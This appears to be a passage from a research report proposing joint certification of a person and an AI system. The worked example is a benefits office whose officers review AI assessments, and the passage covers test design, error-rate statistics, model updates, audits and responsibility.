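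The weekly sample works like the inspection of cleared minefields. It can reveal errors only after patients have received their prescriptions, and it can easily miss rare ones. If one prescription in a hundred were wrong and the physician checked twenty a week, an average week's sample would have only an 18 per cent chance of including a wrong one. If the AI were updated, the first 500 reviews would apply to the old version, so the safest response would be to go back to approving every prescription for a while.

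## How could a joint human-AI certificate work, and what are the objections?

A joint certificate would cover a person and an AI system together, unlike a pilot's type rating or the approval of medical software. The pair would earn it by passing a test of their combined performance, and it would apply to a stated task for a limited time.

### Proposals so far

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. In chess, a centaur is a person and a computer playing as one side. On their project page of the same name, at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they write that each evaluation must specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. They describe performance as *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget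 and *L* is the minutes of human time. Evaluators can set *L* to zero to score the AI alone, or *K* to zero to score the person alone, and so work out what each adds. Haupt and Brynjolfsson are still preparing their own evaluations.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping cheap tests of the model by itself for basic screening, using simulated people while developers refine a design, and bringing in real people when a system is close to release. For a first trial, the paper suggests using real problems from open-source software projects. Some programmers would work alone, others would work with an AI, and an AI would also work alone. The researchers would count how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and test people's unaided skill before and after the trial.

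These tests are mainly meant to compare AI models, not to approve people. *CentaurEval* (2025), which tested 45 participants programming with AI, urges extreme caution about using the test for recruitment or performance reviews.

Other proposals would certify or license only one partner. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body certify how independently an AI agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. To find that level, a standby user would give the agent increasing help until it passed. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not whether a particular user can provide it. *The AI Driver's Licence* would license the user instead.

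Some guidance covers both the human and the AI without prescribing a test. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) considers a system ready only when people and AI can accomplish the mission together, though it acknowledges that judging people's readiness can be subjective. The US government's AI risk framework asks organisations to define, assess and document operators' proficiency (the passage is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*).

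None of these proposals combines a joint test with a certificate that names both the person and the system. The design below takes the joint test from centaur evaluations and most of its safeguards from dog programmes, airport screening and reader studies. The combination, the figures in the examples and the procedure for updates are this report's own, and nobody has tried the design.

### Naming the unit

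Suppose a city council uses an AI system to assess claims for housing benefit. An officer reads each assessment and either accepts it or works out the claim by hand. The certificate would name the officer, the AI system, the task and the screen where the officer reads the assessments.

Besides the AI system's version number, the certificate should list any instructions the council has written for the model and any database connected to it, because a change to either can alter the assessments. The certificate should also state how long officers have for each claim, because they may miss an error in two minutes that they would catch in ten.

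The certificate should cover a narrow task, because passing a test on new claims does not show that an officer can review fraud investigations, where the AI may make different mistakes.

### Building the test

The test claims should be new to both the officer and the AI, so the council could use old claims that it has never released. Two experts would work out the right answer to each one without seeing the AI's assessment, which might sway them.

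The best source of wrong assessments is the model itself. The council can run the certified version on several thousand old claims and keep the assessments it gets wrong. A good model may make too few mistakes for a test, so assessors may have to plant some. Planted errors should look like the model's own and come with equally confident explanations. Otherwise an officer could pass by spotting obvious fakes and still miss real mistakes.

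Officers should not know how many assessments are wrong, and some batches should contain no errors. These batches serve the same purpose as a blank search.

The person supervising the test should not know which assessments are wrong either. This is easier to arrange than in tests with dogs, because a computer can present the claims and record the decisions. If officers only accept or reject, the test can use assessments that the AI produced earlier during ordinary processing, so the AI cannot behave differently because of the test. If officers also question the AI, the test has to run live.

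The certifying body then sets separate limits for misses (wrong assessments that the officer accepts) and false alarms (correct assessments that the officer rejects). As in a dog test, neither limit is very useful without the other.

### Three officers with the same score

Suppose the AI gives 200 assessments, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. Anna accepts 152 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 172 she accepts, 20 are wrong, or 11.6 per cent. If she had accepted everything, 20 per cent would have been wrong, so her checking cuts the error rate among accepted assessments by about two-fifths.

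Her decision to accept or reject is correct in 172 of the 200 cases (152 accepted and 20 rejected), or 86 per cent. Two hypothetical colleagues, Ben and Clare, have the same score.

| | Right assessments accepted | Wrong assessments accepted | Correct decisions | Share of accepted assessments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 152 of 160 (95%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 86% | 11.6% |
| Ben | 160 of 160 (100%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 86% | 14.9% |
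| Clare | 136 of 160 (85%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 86% | 2.9% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 160 of 160 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 80% | 20% |

Ben accepts nearly everything, while Clare catches nine errors in ten but also sends back 24 sound assessments for needless work. The two acceptance rates show this difference, which the accuracy figure hides. Only Clare would pass if the limits were 10 per cent for misses and 20 per cent for false alarms.

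Accuracy is even more misleading when the AI is usually right. If only 2 per cent of its claims at work are wrong and Anna's two acceptance rates stay the same, she will decide correctly 94.1 per cent of the time, while someone who accepts every claim without reading it will score 98 per cent.

The error rate also affects where the limits should be. In the test, Clare has 16 fewer misses than Anna and 16 more false alarms, so she is the better reviewer if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Among 1,000 claims with a 2 per cent error rate, she would have 8 fewer misses but 98 more false alarms. She would then be better only if a miss did more than twelve times as much harm as a false alarm, which it may well do when a family could lose its home.

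Catching an error is only useful if the officer can correct it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether people can detect errors, whether the overseer recognises them, and whether the available interventions work. Suppose each officer gets 90 per cent of claims right by hand, including the ones they reject. Anna would then get about 177 of 200 claims right and Clare 190, compared with 180 if all the claims were done by hand. Anna is therefore slightly less accurate with the AI than without it, though she has far less work to do. To reveal this, the test needs a separate set of claims that officers do without AI.

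Researchers can also measure whether the AI's advice changed the officer's mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes two measures that require the officer to record an answer before seeing the AI's. They are how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Of the 22 studies it reviewed, 20 used this kind of procedure and 20 used novices, so we know much less about how experienced staff would do. If the council's officers normally see the AI's answer first, the certification test should work the same way, because making them answer first might improve their judgement and make their ordinary work look better than it is.

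### How many cases are enough?

If an officer catches 90 per cent of errors, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 per cent. A run of 29 successes therefore rules out a success rate below 90 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate below 99 per cent takes 299 in a row. In general, the number of successes needed is the smallest *n* for which *p*ⁿ is no more than 0.05, where *p* is the required success rate. If one failure is allowed, the test needs 46 trials for 90 per cent and 473 for 99 per cent.

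Only wrong assessments count towards these numbers for misses. If one assessment in five is wrong, an officer must review 145 to see 29 errors, which takes about 24 hours at ten minutes each. If one in fifty were wrong, the test would take about six weeks of full-time work.

Requiring a perfect run is also harsh, because an officer who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. A shorter test would fail fewer good officers but pass more weak ones. Even Anna's test, with 40 errors, leaves considerable doubt about her true rate. She caught half, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 34 to 66 per cent.

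A reasonable compromise is to use the individual test to find people who are clearly unsuitable, and to pool the results of many officers for a more precise estimate of how the average officer performs. If twenty officers each face 15 different errors, the council has 300 results. These are less informative than 300 independent results, because officers with the same training may miss the same errors.

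The mix of errors also matters, because catching 29 arithmetic mistakes is no evidence that an officer would notice the AI applying the wrong rule.

### Expiry, failure and the log

The certificate would expire after a year, or sooner if the AI, the screen or the task changed in a way that mattered. A fixed date is useful even when nothing seems to have changed, because officers may gradually stop checking. The "cyborg gap", the advantage that a person with an AI has over the AI alone, can also shrink as AI improves. The forum post *Cyborg evals* illustrates this gap with chess. The council should therefore measure the AI alone again at each renewal. If officers no longer improve on it, the council needs to redesign their job rather than retest them.

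An officer who fails would practise on the weakness the test revealed. Someone with too many misses would work through wrong assessments and see the answers afterwards. Someone with too many false alarms would learn where the AI is reliable. The retest would use new claims, and the certificate would record the number of attempts.

After certification, the council would log every decision, how long it took and what happened later, such as a successful appeal. Appeals reveal only some mistakes, because a claimant who receives too much money is unlikely to complain. Someone therefore has to recheck a random sample of accepted assessments. If 1 per cent of accepted assessments are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

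*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar audit to detect rubber-stamping, and recommends that overseers give reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. The council could also place seeded cases among ordinary claims to see whether officers stay alert when errors are rare. It would have to remove these cases before anyone received a payment or a refusal.

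### When the model changes

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make its users' decisions less accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 per cent but introduces mistakes with elderly patients. Suppose she double-checks only the predictions for younger patients and catches every error there. If the old version makes 50 errors among 1,000 patients, all with younger patients, she catches them all. If the new version makes 20, all with elderly patients, she misses them all.

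Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in an online game. Paid workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. For each object, they could accept Marvin's advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay to have the correct answer computed, which netted them nothing. Accepting every time also earned nothing on average, so to make money workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

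Halfway through, some players received an updated AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. They did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they did worse than players whose AI had not changed, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Their results later settled, though real users might take longer, since the game told players after every object whether they had been right, and a benefits officer may never learn whether a decision was correct.

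The same paper measures an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In one example, a program for predicting deaths in hospital improved when the researchers trained it on 5,000 cases instead of 200, but the new version was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases that the old version had got right.

Developers can train a model to avoid such losses. Bansal and colleagues minimise

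*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the usual penalty for errors and *D* is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. A larger *λ* makes the update more compatible. At first this cost little accuracy, but very high compatibility could cost a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user.

Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that some updates caused models to get many questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. These losses were greater when the overall improvement was small, so a minor update is not necessarily safe. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but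 its successor answered the howler monkey.

Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify such cases in advance, but no single sign worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old version. This clearly improved overall accuracy in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

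Proposals differ on how much retesting an update should require. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), which is about medical AI, would treat any modification as a new model. That is safe, but frequent updates could invalidate a certificate before the council finished testing its officers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends limited tests for minor changes and a fuller evaluation for major ones, and counts new users and tasks among the changes that matter.

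According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a software tool used in certifying aircraft needs a new approval if a change, however small, affects how its output relates to the purpose of the certification. A joint human-AI certificate could follow a similar rule and require a new approval if an update changes when the user should trust the AI.

The council could answer it in stages. It would first run the old and new versions on the same stored claims, which requires no officers, and examine the claims that only the new version gets wrong. If these are few and of a kind officers already check, the certificates would continue and officers would receive a short notice. If the new errors fall where officers tend to trust the AI, a sample of officers would review such claims without knowing what had changed. If the officers missed too many of the errors, all officers would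 need training and a retest on the affected part of the task.

The notice should be selective. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that many changes alter how people should rely on a system but are too small to require a new assessment under EU law. Because telling users about every change would overwhelm them, the paper proposes disclosing only those that exceed set thresholds.

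One objection is that commercial models change too often for a joint certificate to work. The council can address this by specifying a fixed version in its contract and accepting updates a few times a year. An urgent security fix could not wait, so a second officer might have to check decisions until the tests were complete. A supplier that refuses to announce changes is not suitable for certified work.

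Software can also limit what an update can change. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes systems in which the model can only choose between fixed sequences of steps, and ordinary software computes every number that enters the decision. A limit on errors can then still hold after the model is replaced. The guarantee does not cover what an officer later does with the result, but such a system should need fewer retests.

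### Individuals, roles or samples of users

There may be too many users for a certifying body to test them all, even if it covers only work where mistakes are serious. It can choose between three kinds of approval.

| Approval covers | Who takes the test | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person with the system | Every user | This person can do the task with this version | Cost rises with every user |
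| A role with the system | A random sample of trained staff | Most people in the role can do the task | Some weak reviewers go unnoticed |
| The system for a type of user | A sample from many workplaces | Users of this type perform well enough on average | The employer's own staff may differ |

Testing a sample saves a lot of money but leaves more doubt about each person. If 20 randomly chosen officers from a large staff all pass, as many as 14 per cent of the staff might still fail (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Reducing that limit to 5 per cent requires 59 passes and no failures.

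Individual certificates make the most sense where one person's mistake could do serious, irreversible harm and nobody else will check the decision. For the benefits office, approving the role is probably enough if the council also audits decisions. The council could start by testing every officer in one office. If officers with the same training perform similarly, testing a sample will be enough from then on. If some miss five times as many errors as others, the average is a poor guide to how any one officer performs.

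Organisations need approval too, because even a good reviewer can check little in two minutes per claim. An article in TIME proposes combining qualifications for individual users and their organisations. A council might have to show that its officers have enough time to review each claim and can overrule the AI without damaging their careers.

### Is it worth the cost?

Tests with people are expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* gives the example of 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour, which means paying for 50 hours of work before other expenses. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing test platforms and using simulated people for early trials. They warn that simulated people probably underrepresent human fatigue and bias, so real people would still have to take the certification test.

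The council would have to weigh the time spent on certification against the errors it might prevent. Suppose the council handles 50,000 claims a year and the AI gets 2 per cent wrong. If officers miss half of these errors, 500 wrong assessments get through, and if they miss a tenth, only 100 do. Testing 20 officers for 24 hours each takes 480 hours, or a little over an hour for each wrong decision avoided. That seems a modest amount of time, although it excludes the work of preparing the test, retraining officers and dealing with extra false alarms. It also assumes that certification would reduce the share of errors officers miss from a half to a tenth, which nobody has shown. The council could test this by introducing certification in randomly chosen offices first and comparing their error rates with those of the others.

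### Coaching and false assurance

People will prepare for the test, and some preparation is welcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. An officer who has practised finding the model's typical mistakes should do better both in the test and at work.

Harmful coaching teaches officers to recognise particular claims, or to reject more assessments than usual during the test. Using new claims prevents the first, and the limit on false alarms discourages the second. The AI's supplier should not see the claims either, since it could improve the model on those claims alone. Officers may still be more careful in the test than at work, which is another reason to use seeded cases.

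A certificate could also make things worse by giving managers a reason to stop checking. To discourage this, the certificate should state the two acceptance rates, the number of cases behind them, the AI version and the expiry date. "Accepted 4 of 40 wrong assessments" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "certified". Some managers will still look only for the word "certified", so the certifying body should make audits a condition of keeping the certificate.

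### Who gets the blame?

A company could use certification to shift blame from its product to the person who approved the output. European law already leaves some questions of responsibility unclear. For example, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a customer's human overseer would be bound by the AI provider's interpretation of fairness or could apply a different one.

The certificate should therefore report the AI's error rate alongside the officer's. In Anna's test, the AI produced 40 wrong assessments and she stopped 20 of them. A report that included only the 20 she missed would leave out half of the AI's errors.

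After a serious mistake at work, the council could give the same claim, mixed in with others, to several certified officers. If most of them also accept the wrong assessment, the AI, the screen or the time limit needs to change, and it makes little sense to blame the officer who happened to receive the claim. If nearly all of them catch it, the officer who made the mistake may have been careless, or tired after too many claims. In either case, the developer should remain responsible for faults in the model and should not be able to use the certificate to avoid that responsibility.

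### Harms that no user can see

Even an excellent reviewer cannot see some failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, and that testing before release cannot identify everything a flexible agent might do. *VITAL* (2026), on AI agents in drug development, describes how later steps can build on an early error and produce a result that is technically coherent but wrong for its context. An officer who sees only the final assessment may be unable to tell that the AI began with another person's income.

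Letting reviewers see the intermediate steps would help with that error, but not with patterns across many decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of an employer who invites three of ten female applicants and four of ten male ones. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which might count as unfair under the provider's standard. A reviewer who sees one application at a time cannot notice this gap. With so few applicants it could easily be chance, so someone has to look at the figures for thousands of decisions.

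A joint certificate also would not show whether an AI could help a criminal, because the certified users are people trying to do their jobs properly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons, already test a person and an AI together. These tests need participants who try to cause harm under controlled conditions, and they must happen before the model reaches its users. Developers would still need to test the model alone to find rare failures.
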